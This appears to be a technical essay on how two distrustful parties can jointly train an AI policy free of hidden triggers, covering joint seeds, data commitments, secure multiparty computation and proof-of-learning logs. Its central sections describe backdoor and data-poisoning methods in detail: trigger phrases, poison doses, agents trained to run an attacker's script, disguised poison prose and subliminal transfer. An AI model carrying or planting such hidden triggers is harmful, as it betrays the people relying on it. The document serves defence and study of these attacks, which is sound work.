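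So A and B should publish commitments to the data, in a fixed order, and to the whole training recipe before they toss coins for the seed. The recipe has to include the random number generator, how each sub-seed is derived and when training stops. If A could choose any of the last 1,000 checkpoints as the final P, it would regain its ten bits of choice. If the parties plan to train several candidates and keep the best, the recipe also has to include the number of candidates and the test for choosing between them.

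Recent work on verified training applies parts of this rule. *zkUnlearner* (2025) considers a trainer that must prove it has removed somebody's data from a model. A dishonest trainer could search for other small batches of examples that produce nearly the same updates, then claim to have used those. The paper proposes using publicly verifiable randomness to pick the batches, which leaves the trainer far less room to search. It states as a theorem that this greatly lowers the chance of a successful forgery, but leaves quantifying that chance to future research.

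*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof that a language model came from a public starting model by further training on committed data. The training batches are chosen either from a public seed, which lets anyone replay the selection, or by a private draw that the trainer proves correct. The starting weights are public, so nobody has to generate randomness for them. But if whoever made the public model hid an escape clause in it, the proof would not reveal the clause, because it certifies only the further training.

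*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) certifies the training of larger language models, with up to 2 billion parameters. The trainer's software records a fingerprint of every update and of the data behind it, and replays a random sample of the updates. The guarantee assumes that the verifier already has the full starting state, meaning the initial weights and the optimizer's initial settings. If A alone had drawn those weights from a rigged distribution, the record would still pass as long as every later update was correct. B can easily meet the assumption, because expanding a joint seed into starting weights takes no training. B can compute the weights on its own machine and compare them with the first entry in A's record.

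## Agreeing on the data and the training recipe

A joint seed stops A from manipulating the randomness in training, but A can still put its escape clause into the data or the recipe. Suppose the training examples for P include a few hundred old reports in which one reading ends in 7313 and the recorded decision always lets A keep its water. P will learn this pattern along with the water-sharing rule. If B repeats the training with the agreed seed, it will get exactly the same weights, with the same escape clause. A perfect check of the run shows only that the weights *w* follow from the recipe *R*, the data *D* and the seed *r*, so A and B also have to agree on *R* and *D*, and B has to understand what they contain.

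### How few documents it takes

Earlier work on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. The other half used only the two smaller sizes, with half or double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each run's data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write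 gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of model size, data size and number of poisoned documents.

The attack by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and they saw no success with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Although that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, it was no better protected. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

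Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also didn't test whether the trigger survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In their language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went on to test post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for this second stage. The poisoned text trained the models to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path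 containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. Without a trigger it almost never did so, and its scores on ordinary tasks matched those of an unpoisoned model.

These rates came from a dose of 0.1%, or about 500,000 poisoned documents, which is 200 times the lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tried (2,500 documents). At that lowest dose, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The scoring was also generous, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, whereas A needs P to obey on one particular dry day. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after the main training, and A may need far more to put a dependable escape clause in a finished agent.

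A may be able to meet that requirement. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder, unlike an outsider, can poison much or even all of the data. A helps choose the data, so it has more freedom than an outsider, though B is watching. The most effective poison in the work by Hu and colleagues was also the least conspicuous: ordinary prose that stated the trigger rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, such documents reached 92.7%, while imitation conversations that showed the behaviour reached only 3.2%. For the river policy, A could add a page from a fake operating manual stating that readings with a certain ending indicate a sensor fault, and that the dam reporting such a reading may hold its water.

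Kaneko proved that a trigger planted through poisoned labels alone can't be cryptographically protected, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that statistical defences would probably expose attempts to plant one through data. This helps B, because the planted documents aren't guaranteed to stay hidden, but B still has to find them.

### Fixing the list and striking from it

The parties first need a fixed list of documents to discuss. They compute a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. They then hash the fingerprints in pairs and repeat this with the results until one value is left. Publishing that value commits them to every document and its position. To prove later that a document was on the list, a party needs to show only one hash per level, which is 30 hashes for a billion documents. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*,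 Shavit (2023) proposes checking large training runs through the chips they use, and suggests that trainers commit to their data batches and hyperparameters before they start. A and B must do so before they toss for the seed.

The commitment prevents later changes but doesn't show that the data are harmless, so each party can also have a veto, which lets it strike any document without giving a reason. B will want to screen A's contributions automatically, and it should keep its screening methods secret until A has committed to a list of candidates. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden behaviour in AI systems, describes a fictional attack in which spies work out how a company filters its data and then write poison that passes. Shavit similarly notes that inspectors can build up a secret collection of tests, because the trainer has to commit without knowing them.

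The filter has to be extremely good. If A plants 2,500 documents and B's filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain. If it catches 99%, A needs to plant 25,000 for 250 to remain. Spot checks by human readers are nearly useless when there are so few poisoned documents. The training corpus for Souly and colleagues' largest model had some 155 million documents, if ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. A random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1.6% chance of containing even one of the 250.

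A party could also abuse its veto. A could strike the records of every drought in which it had to release water, so P would learn little about what to do in the next one. The parties could allow vetoes only against whole sources, or replace each struck document with another drawn at random from the same source.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with auditable records of which data a developer used and where they came from. B can then concentrate its search on material that A could have influenced. River gauges could sign each reading when they take it, so that A can't rewrite the figures years later.

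One party could plant documents in a corpus of public web text even if neither party supplied it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a suitable web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished training corpus. To get 250 documents in, an outsider would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting makes feasible. A could do this before suggesting the corpus. An archive whose hash was published before the negotiations began would be safer, because A would have had to plant its documents before it knew it wanted the exit.

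### Dropping half the corpus at random

The parties could also commit to twice as much data as they need and use the coins to pick which half to train on. If A has planted 250 documents, an average of 125 will be in the chosen half. The standard deviation is about 8, so the chance that 100 or fewer are chosen is about one in 1,000.

It is unclear whether cutting 250 poisoned documents to 125 would stop the attack. Souly and colleagues found that 250 worked and 100 didn't, but they tested no dose in between. A also knows the subsampling rule, so it can plant more documents to compensate. If the parties will drop half the corpus, A can plant 500 documents and expect 250 to survive. If they keep only 1%, A needs 25,000, and the parties need a clean corpus 100 times larger than the one they train on. In both cases, the share of poison in the data stays the same on average. Subsampling increases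 the number of documents A must plant by the same factor as the size of the corpus the parties must collect. This helps against an outsider who can place only a limited number of documents, but it hardly hinders a partner who can supply as many as it likes.

It is more effective against a plan that depends on particular documents. If an escape clause works only when ten specific documents are all in the training set, the chance that all ten are kept is 1 in 1,024.

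The rejected half may be more useful if A wants to keep its data confidential. A can open those documents for B to inspect, since P will never train on them. About 125 of the 250 planted documents are in this half. If an inspector had a 5% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^125, or about 0.2%. Assuming independence overstates B's chance of detecting them, because a filter that misses one document written to a certain design will probably miss the rest.

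### Giving each contributor one vote

Another defence limits how much any document can do, whether or not anyone recognises it. The parties split the data into *k* separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every decision. A planted document lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the leading answer and may add one to the runner-up. If the leading answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then *m* planted documents cannot change the result as long as

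2*m* < *n*₁ − *n*₂.

This is a partition-based certificate, and it holds whatever the documents contain. If 900 of the 1,001 models vote to release water and the rest vote against, planting up to 399 documents cannot change the decision.

This protection lowers the quality of the models. To withstand 250 planted documents, the parties need at least 501 models, even if all the models agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model among them would leave each with about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model. The river policy might be simple enough for such small models, but a general-purpose agent wouldn't be.

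The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one document can corrupt a whole model. Fewer models might be enough in practice if a joint seed assigned the documents to the parts, so that A couldn't concentrate its poison in a few of them. With ten parts, each would get about 25 of the 250 planted documents. But A could again plant ten times as many.

The parties can also divide the data by contributor. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari et al., 2022) does this in secure multiparty computation. Each data owner trains a model on its own data. The protocol then removes models that perform badly on a validation set and takes a majority vote of the rest, so a contributor has one vote however many poisoned documents it holds. If every honest model gives the same answer, a minority of dishonest contributors can't change it.

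With only two contributors, a majority requires both votes, so when the models disagree, the outcome depends on the rule for ties. If B's model wins ties, B decides every disputed case and could have an escape clause of its own. If a coin flip decides, A's trigger works half the time. If P falls back on a default action, either party can force that action whenever it likes. For example, if the default is that both dams hold their water, A can use its trigger to keep its own water, but not to get B's. A third model trained on data from both sides would settle every dispute, but A and B would then face their original problem of keeping hidden triggers out of a model.

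With a real third contributor that A doesn't control, the two honest parties would have a majority. Honest models will still sometimes disagree on close decisions, and A's vote can then decide the outcome.

### When one party writes the recipe

The recipe is much shorter than the data, but B may be less able to judge it if only A knows how to train such policies. A could propose, supposedly to save memory, an encoding that gives readings ending in 7313 their own symbol, which would make the trigger easier to learn. A could also write a cleaning rule that labels examples that contradict the trigger "sensor errors" and removes them. B could read every line of the recipe and still miss the purpose of these steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the trainer supplies the expertise.

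B can rely less on A by starting from a recipe that others have published. Hu and colleagues, for example, built their agents by adapting open-source training pipelines. A then has to justify only its changes to that recipe. To test each change, the parties can train two small models on the same data and seed, one with the change and one without, and drop the change if it brings no improvement. Where A says several encodings would work equally well, the parties can use the coins to choose one. A then has to rig all of them or risk losing its hidden trigger.

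None of this shows that a component is safe, because it can improve P and also help A hide a trigger. A small trial may not reveal what the component does in a much larger model. B could hire its own expert, but would then have to trust that expert.

### Reinforcement learning and live data

With reinforcement learning, part of the training data doesn't exist when the run begins. Shavit notes that it is not obvious how to extend advance commitments to this case.

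The difficulty is smaller when P trains entirely inside a simulator that draws its random events from the joint seed. Once the parties commit to the simulator and the reward function (the program that scores each decision), A can no longer influence the examples. The parties should read the reward function especially closely, because P learns to do whatever that function rewards. If the reward function is a trained network, it could have an escape clause too, so the parties have to build it under the same rules as P.

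Human ratings and live measurements are harder to control. If A's staff rate P's decisions during training, they can watch the half-trained policy and approve decisions that favour A whenever a reading has the ending A has chosen as a trigger. Publishing a hash of each batch of ratings stops A from changing them later, but A can still bias them before the hash is published. One remedy is to have both parties rate every decision and train P only on ratings on which they agree. A can still exclude examples it dislikes by disagreeing, but it can't add one alone.

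A clean reinforcement-learning stage won't necessarily remove a trigger that was introduced earlier. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, the file-path trigger worked on 91.3% of prompts before that stage and on 92.7% after it.

### Data written by another model

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. A could use this to pass on an exit through data that contain no sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect known as subliminal learning. They took a teacher that named owls as its favourite animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student began to name owls too, although the numbers contained no mention of owls for a filter to remove.

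The effect can also transfer a trigger. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It still did so on 20.2% of prompts when the teacher had never trained on the names. The two models shared a base model, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

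If the effect needed this shared origin, a fresh joint seed would protect B, because P would start from weights that no earlier teacher had. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that assumes shared starting weights, and they found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

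The most systematic test, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), suggests the opposite. It varied what teacher and student had in common and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. In the table, the first figure is the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded every control's. The second is the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

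| What teacher and student share | Pythia, 160 million parameters | OLMo, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97%, gain 35.3 | 86%, gain 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47%, gain 6.0 | 37%, gain 2.1 |
| Training data only (for Pythia, the order; for OLMo, the corpus) | 16%, gain 1.9 | 48%, gain 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, gain 0.8 | 37%, gain 2.5 |

In Pythia, transfer was much weaker when the starting weights differed, though one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher still gained 61 points. Starting weights mattered less in OLMo, where sharing the corpus helped transfer slightly more than sharing the starting weights did. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. These experiments used small models and simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues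 tested their trigger only between models with the same base, so neither study shows whether a trigger would pass to a student with different starting weights.

A fresh seed may therefore weaken this route, but B shouldn't rely on the seed to block it completely. The seed helps only if P trains from scratch. If P starts from a public model, A can build its teacher from the same model. A must also commit to the teacher's output before the toss. Otherwise, A could expand the seed into P's starting weights and train a matching teacher from them.

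Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappears when training changes all the weights instead of only a small added set (a technique called LoRA), but Tang and colleagues found the effect even when all the weights were trained. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding but found no effect in one model, Ministral.

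B might be able to look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare the weight changes that several data sets from the same teacher produce in a student with the same base model. The data sets cover different tasks, but the hidden trait pushes the weights in a common direction, which their method recovers and can then suppress. They report success with animal preferences. A trait that appears only with a trigger could be harder to recognise, even if the method finds its direction.

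B is safer refusing data from any model that A has trained. If P needs a teacher, A and B can train one together under the same rules for data, recipe and coins.

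## Training inside a secure multiparty computation

Even after A and B have fixed the data, the recipe and the seed, A can compute some steps differently if it trains P alone, or attach a signature checker to the finished network. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the two agents train P together on numbers that neither can read. Each machine holds a random-looking share of every weight, and the agents combine the shares only at the end.

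### Calculating with shares

In additive secret sharing, the owner of a number *x* splits it into two shares that add up to *x* modulo some fixed number. Real systems mostly use 2^64, but 100 is easier to follow. To share 6, A could keep 71 and send 35 to B, because 71 + 35 = 106, which is 6 modulo 100. B learns nothing about *x* from the 35, because each possible *x* matches exactly one share that A could hold, and all of those shares are equally likely.

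Adding two secret numbers takes no communication, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying a secret number by one that both parties know takes no communication either. Multiplying two secret numbers *x* and *y* is harder, because the product includes terms that multiply A's shares by B's.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c* = *a*·*b*. The parties hold all three as shares before the calculation starts. They compute shares of *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, and then reveal *d* and *e* to each other. These values give nothing away, because *a* and *b* are random and the parties use them only once. The product is then

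*z* = *c* + *d*·*b* + *e*·*a* + *d*·*e*.

Replacing *x* with *a* + *d* and *y* with *b* + *e* confirms that this equals *x*·*y*. Each party can work out its share of *z* alone, since *d* and *e* are now public. One of them also adds *d*·*e*. With *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. The shares could look like this:

| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
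|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 6 | 71 | 35 |
| *y* | 7 | 18 | 89 |
| *a* | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| *b* | 3 | 90 | 13 |
| *c* | 6 | 27 | 79 |
| *d* (revealed) | 4 | 21 | 83 |
| *e* (revealed) | 4 | 28 | 76 |
| *z* | 42 | 3 | 39 |

A's last entry is 27 + 4·90 + 4·50 + 4·4 = 603, which is 3 modulo 100. B's is 79 + 4·13 + 4·52 = 339, which is 39 modulo 100. The same formula works for whole matrices, so the parties can multiply all the inputs of a layer by all its weights in one exchange.

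The triples don't depend on the training data, so the parties can prepare them before training, in an "offline" phase. Many systems leave this to an outside dealer. But a dealer could tell A the values of *a* and *b*, which would let A work out *x* and *y* from *d* and *e*, or could make *c* too large by 1, which would make the product too large by 1. If A and B can't agree on a dealer, they have to produce the triples themselves with further cryptography, which takes more computation and communication.

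### One training step

Suppose that P has only one layer. It multiplies a report *x* by the weights *w* and turns the result into a probability *p* that B should release water. If the correct answer is *y* (1 for release, 0 for hold) and the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent changes the weights to

*w* − η·(*p* − *y*)·*x*.

When the weights, the reports and the answers are all secret, the step breaks down as follows:

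| Operation | Communication between A and B |
|---|---|
| Multiply the weights by the report | One exchange, using a Beaver triple |
| Turn the result into the probability *p* | Many exchanges |
| Subtract the correct answer | None |
| Multiply the difference by the report | One exchange, using a Beaver triple |
| Multiply by the public learning rate and update the weights | None, apart from rounding |

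The probability is slow to compute because shares directly support only addition and multiplication. To find out whether a secret number is negative, the parties convert it into shares of its separate bits and evaluate a logical circuit on them. They can approximate an exponential as (1 + *x*/256)^256, which takes eight squarings, each requiring its own exchange between the parties. Division takes a series of multiplications that converge on the answer.

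Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use such operations in every layer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify three slow ones in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a survey of methods for running transformers on private inputs. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, needs an exponential for each score, a division, and usually a search for the largest score. The activation function GELU needs comparisons and a polynomial. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a layer, needs the inverse of a square root. Some designers replace the exponential with a simple square, but this changes what the network computes, so they often have to retrain it to recover its accuracy.

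Training adds the derivatives of these operations and the optimizer's arithmetic. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) breaks down the time taken to train all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters, on texts of 512 tokens. The backward pass (which computes the gradients) and the optimizer together took 73% of the time. Softmax took 75%, counting its share of the backward pass. Attention compares every token with every other, so the work softmax requires grows with the square of the text's length.

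The backward pass can require much less communication than this. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept RoBERTa-large's original weights public and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Its backward pass needed about one seventh of the forward pass's communication because it reused values from the forward pass and otherwise multiplied mostly by public weights.

Rounding causes another difficulty. Shares are whole numbers, so the parties store a fraction by multiplying it by a power of two, usually 2^16, and dropping any remaining fractional part. With 2^16, the number 1.5 becomes 98,304. A product of two such numbers contains the factor 2^16 twice, so the parties have to divide by it once. Each party can divide its own share without communicating, but the result is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Xie and colleagues estimate that this happens with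 probability of about |*x*|·2^−31 for a product of size |*x*|. A training step rounds millions of numbers, so failures are common.

Xie and colleagues accept the failures and discard the training steps they affect. The protocol checks on shares whether any gradient is implausibly large and, if so, leaves the weights unchanged, without revealing this to either party. It discarded about 10% of the steps when texts averaged 17 tokens, and half when they averaged 100. Accuracy was still within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. On one task, accuracy was 65.7% when the protocol discarded the affected steps, compared with 52.7%, close to guessing, when it kept them.

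Which steps fail depends on the random shares as well as the seed, so a second run with the same seed can produce different weights. B therefore couldn't check such a run afterwards by repeating it with the same seed.

### What A can no longer do

While the weights exist only as shares, A can't attach a signature checker to them or test a half-trained P for useful quirks.

The parties can also generate the random numbers for training inside the protocol. For each one, A and B each contribute a number from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and the protocol adds the two modulo 2^64. The sum is uniformly distributed if at least one of them chose at random, and neither party learns it. A therefore can't rig the starting weights, which the random-features construction requires. A also can't reject a seed it dislikes, as it could in an ordinary coin toss, where one side learns the result first. Converting the sums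 to normally distributed numbers takes logarithms and cosines, which are slow to compute on secret shares, but the starting weights need this only once.

Both parties also have to follow the same program. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HawkEye*, point out that the sequence of operations in such a program must not depend on the secret inputs, or it would reveal something about them. Because the sequence is fixed, their tool can calculate how much communication a training program will need without running it. The fixed sequence also assures B that A can't depart from the agreed number of steps.

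These protections fail if information about the weights leaks during the run. To save time, several protocols for training language models reveal intermediate results to the party that supplies the data. Xie and colleagues found that the data owner could use the network's internal values for a single batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the hidden adapter that agreed with the finished one on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy built from the final scores alone agreed on about 94%. If A could build such a copy halfway through, it could test the copy for quirks and stop the run if it didn't like the results.

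B should be equally wary of protocols that save time by moving part of the network out of the MPC. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), each participant keeps a local model for its own data, and only a shared upper part runs on shares. According to the paper, this allows training of complex networks that were infeasible to train entirely in MPC. In the river case, A alone would control the layers that read A's reports and could hide its trigger detector there.

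### When a party breaks the rules

The description so far assumes that both parties follow their instructions. A protocol with passive security protects against a party that follows its instructions but tries to work out the other's secrets from what it sees. Active security also protects against a party that departs from its instructions. Passive security may be enough for two hospitals that want to pool patient records and have no reason to sabotage the result, but A does have a reason to sabotage it.

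Plain shares don't protect against this. If A adds 1 to its share of a number, the number itself goes up by 1, and B can't detect the change from its own share. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations with small models that a participant who breaks the rules can corrupt a model trained under passive security with almost no risk of detection.

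Authenticated shares make such changes detectable. The parties jointly create a random key Δ, which each holds only as a share. For every secret value *v*, they also hold shares of a tag, Δ·*v*. Suppose Δ is 17, split into 5 for A and 12 for B, and *v* is 42. The tag is 17·42 = 714, split into 300 for A and 414 for B. (This example uses ordinary arithmetic to keep the numbers readable.)

When the parties reveal *v*, each subtracts *v* times its share of the key Δ from its share of the tag. A gets 300 − 42·5 = 90 and B gets 414 − 42·12 = −90. The results add up to zero, so the value is genuine. If A had changed its share so that *v* came out as 43, the results would be 85 and −102, which add up to −17. To hide the change, A would have to add 17 to its result, but 17 is Δ, which A doesn't know. Both parties commit to their results before revealing them, so A can't wait for B's −102 and then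 announce 102.

The parties can keep values tagged throughout a calculation by adding the tags whenever they add values and applying the Beaver formula to tags as well. To check many values at once, they can multiply them by jointly generated random numbers, add up the results and check only the total. In *CompactTag*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tested one setting with 64-bit values in which a false value passes the check with a probability of about 2^−57.

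Wang and colleagues timed the training of a transformer encoder, a stack of layers that reads text, with vectors of 1,024 numbers. Two servers with graphics processors, connected at 14 gigabits per second, needed 40.7 seconds per training example with the earlier method, and computing the tags took about 30% of that. A faster way of computing tags for matrix products cut the total to 28.9 seconds per example. At that speed, one pass through 100,000 old dam reports would take about 33 days.

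These times cover only the online phase. The offline phase must produce the authenticated triples, and Wang and colleagues explain that most of the computation takes place there. The total time is therefore considerably longer.

*MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (Liu and Xing, 2020) presents an actively secure protocol, which protects an honest party even when most of the others cheat. Training took about twice as long as with passively secure designs on a local network, and 2.7 times as long over a long-distance one. The extra time is modest given that A would certainly try to cheat, but it adds to the much larger slowdown from computing on shares at all.

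### Measured training times

Researchers have trained neural networks in MPC for about a decade. Ruan and colleagues describe SecureML (2017) as the pioneering system. *QUOTIENT* (2019) reported training more than 50 times faster than the best earlier two-party method over a long-distance network. *FALCON* (2020) added protection against parties that break the rules, provided most parties are honest. CryptGPU ran the calculations on graphics processors, and Keller and Sun computed softmax more exactly instead of using a crude approximation. According to Xie and colleagues, general frameworks of this kind mostly trained image classifiers and couldn't fine-tune a language model without further work.

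The measurements for transformers are recent. All the rows below involve two parties. The sessions on RoBERTa-large used short film reviews.

| Source | What the parties trained | Security | Network | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | An adapter for RoBERTa-large | Passive | Local, 3 Gbit/s | 2.5 hours, 3.9 TB per party |
| Xie and colleagues | The same adapter | Passive | Long-distance, 200 Mbit/s | 27.7 hours, 3.9 TB per party |
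| *SecP-Tuning* | A prompt for RoBERTa-large | Passive | Local, 3 Gbit/s | 8.8 hours, 14.2 TB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | All the weights of RoBERTa-large | Passive | Local, 3 Gbit/s | 65.9 hours, 67.4 TB |
| Wang and colleagues | A transformer encoder | Active | 14 Gbit/s | 28.9 seconds per example |

The adapter sessions were tiny by ordinary standards. The adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers (16 pairs of matrices, each 1,024 by 4), or roughly 0.04% of the whole model. The training data was 32 labelled reviews, each used 150 times. The parties computed only the last eight of the model's 24 layers on shares. The data owner ran the first 16 alone, which is possible because their weights are public. The times exclude the offline phase, which was handled by a trusted dealer and added about a quarter to the communication.

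The 11-fold difference between the two networks matters for parties that distrust each other. A and B would probably want to keep their machines in separate places, so every exchange would have to travel between the two sites. If they put both machines in one building to save time, whoever runs the building might be able to read both sets of shares.

The prompt result comes from avoiding the backward pass. *SecP-Tuning* tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the ones that work best, which requires only forward passes. But Xie and colleagues found that another forward-only method needed 929 steps to train their adapter, compared with 58 for ordinary gradient descent, and about 24 times as much communication. Each step also required more communication because it ran the forward pass twice. On the film reviews, a step took 39.4 GB, compared with 25.9 GB for gradient descent.

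Training can be much faster when less of it runs on shares. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained selected weights of BERT-large, a model of similar size, between a client and a server. On graphics processors, a batch of 32 examples took between 0.7 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the rounding method. These times, too, are for passive security, and they don't show how long it would take to train a whole network.

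If Liu and Xing's factors applied to the adapter, active security would raise its training time to about 5 hours locally and 75 hours over the long-distance network. This is only a rough guess, because their factors come from a different protocol. Training a small river policy still seems feasible, but training every weight of a large language model from scratch would take much longer, since the 65.9-hour session started from a finished model and used only a handful of reviews. Starting from a finished model takes less computation, but, as with verified fine-tuning, the protocol would not reveal an escape clause that the model's maker had hidden in it.

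### Secret data and early exits

MPC computes correctly on whatever data it receives. If A's reports include a few hundred poisoned examples, the protocol will train P on them, and the tags will show that every step was correct. Secrecy makes the problem worse because B can't read A's examples. Filtering and voting can both run on shares, but B has to design these checks without seeing the data, and each one adds computation.

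Revealing the data would let B inspect them, but it would also remove most of the reason for using MPC. If the data, the recipe and the seed are all public, each party can train P on its own machines at ordinary speed and compare the result with the other's. MPC is worth the slowdown mainly when the data have to stay private, which is also when B is least able to look for poison.

As a compromise, the parties could reveal the data they don't need to keep secret. A might publish its old gauge readings, for example, and keep only its customers' water orders secret. B could then inspect the readings closely and limit what the secret orders can influence.

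The end of the run is another weak point, because A and B reveal the weights by exchanging their shares, and one of them will receive the other's first. If A receives B's shares first, it can assemble P, test it, and refuse to send its own shares if it dislikes the result. Active security lets B detect false shares, but it can't force A to send any. Cleve proved that the same unfairness is unavoidable in two-party coin tossing. A rule against restarts again keeps A from getting another draw.

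A can also ruin a run without learning anything, by sending a false value that makes the check fail. The sum of −17 in the example shows that somebody cheated but not who, since B could have produced it just as easily. It is therefore hard to make the cheater forfeit a deposit unless the protocol has another way to identify the cheater.

With a third server, two honest parties could finish the computation if the other stopped. Li and colleagues describe a form of secret sharing in which three parties hold overlapping pieces, so that multiplication needs no Beaver triples. But any two parties can combine their pieces and read everything, so A would only need to collude with the third server.

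Once the parties have revealed the weights, MPC no longer protects P. A has a complete copy, which it can search for ordinary weak points or alter and run at its own dam. Comparing hashes of the weights right after the exchange would show that both parties received the same P, but not that both are still running it a month later.

A and B could avoid this by never revealing the weights, keeping P as shares and calculating every decision together. The policy makes one decision a day, so even a slow protocol would be fast enough. Neither party could then alter P on its own, provided the protocol has active security. But P would work only as long as both take part. In a dry month, A could escape the agreement without a hidden trigger by switching off its machine. B would at least see that happen, and the two could agree on a penalty for it beforehand.

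An outsider gains much less from this than A and B do. If the owner of a third dam wants to join a year later, the shares and tags won't convince the owner that P is clean, because A and B could have faked the whole exchange together. The new owner would need evidence they can check for themselves.

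## Proof-of-learning logs and the attacks on them

A training log avoids the slowness of MPC, because A trains P alone at ordinary speed and B re-runs only parts of it afterwards. The owner of a third dam could check the same log a year later, provided A still has the data.

### What A logs and what B re-runs

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the scheme that later work builds on. During training, the trainer records:

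- the weights after every *k* steps, where one step processes one batch of examples
- the position in the data set of every example in each batch
- a hash of each batch's examples
- the hyperparameters, the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function, which measures the network's error

The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp. The scheme doesn't change the training itself, and it adds little overhead because developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash. The hashes let the trainer keep the examples private until the verifier asks for them, while preventing the trainer from swapping them for others later.

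The verifier checks the log as follows:

1. It examines the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. For each epoch (one full pass through the data), it picks the *Q* segments in which the weights moved furthest.
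4. For each of these segments, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps with the logged examples and settings.
5. It compares its own result, *W*′, with the checkpoint *W* that the trainer logged, and accepts the segment if

*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ δ.

Here *d* is a distance between two sets of weights, such as the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per weight. The verifier fixes the tolerance δ beforehand. The log passes if every segment the verifier replays passes.

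Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers, which they trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. If the trainer saves the weights after every step, the verifier can replay one step per epoch, or 200 steps in total. If the trainer saves them every 100 steps, replaying one segment per epoch takes 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the run. More frequent checkpoints reduce the verifier's computation but take up more storage.

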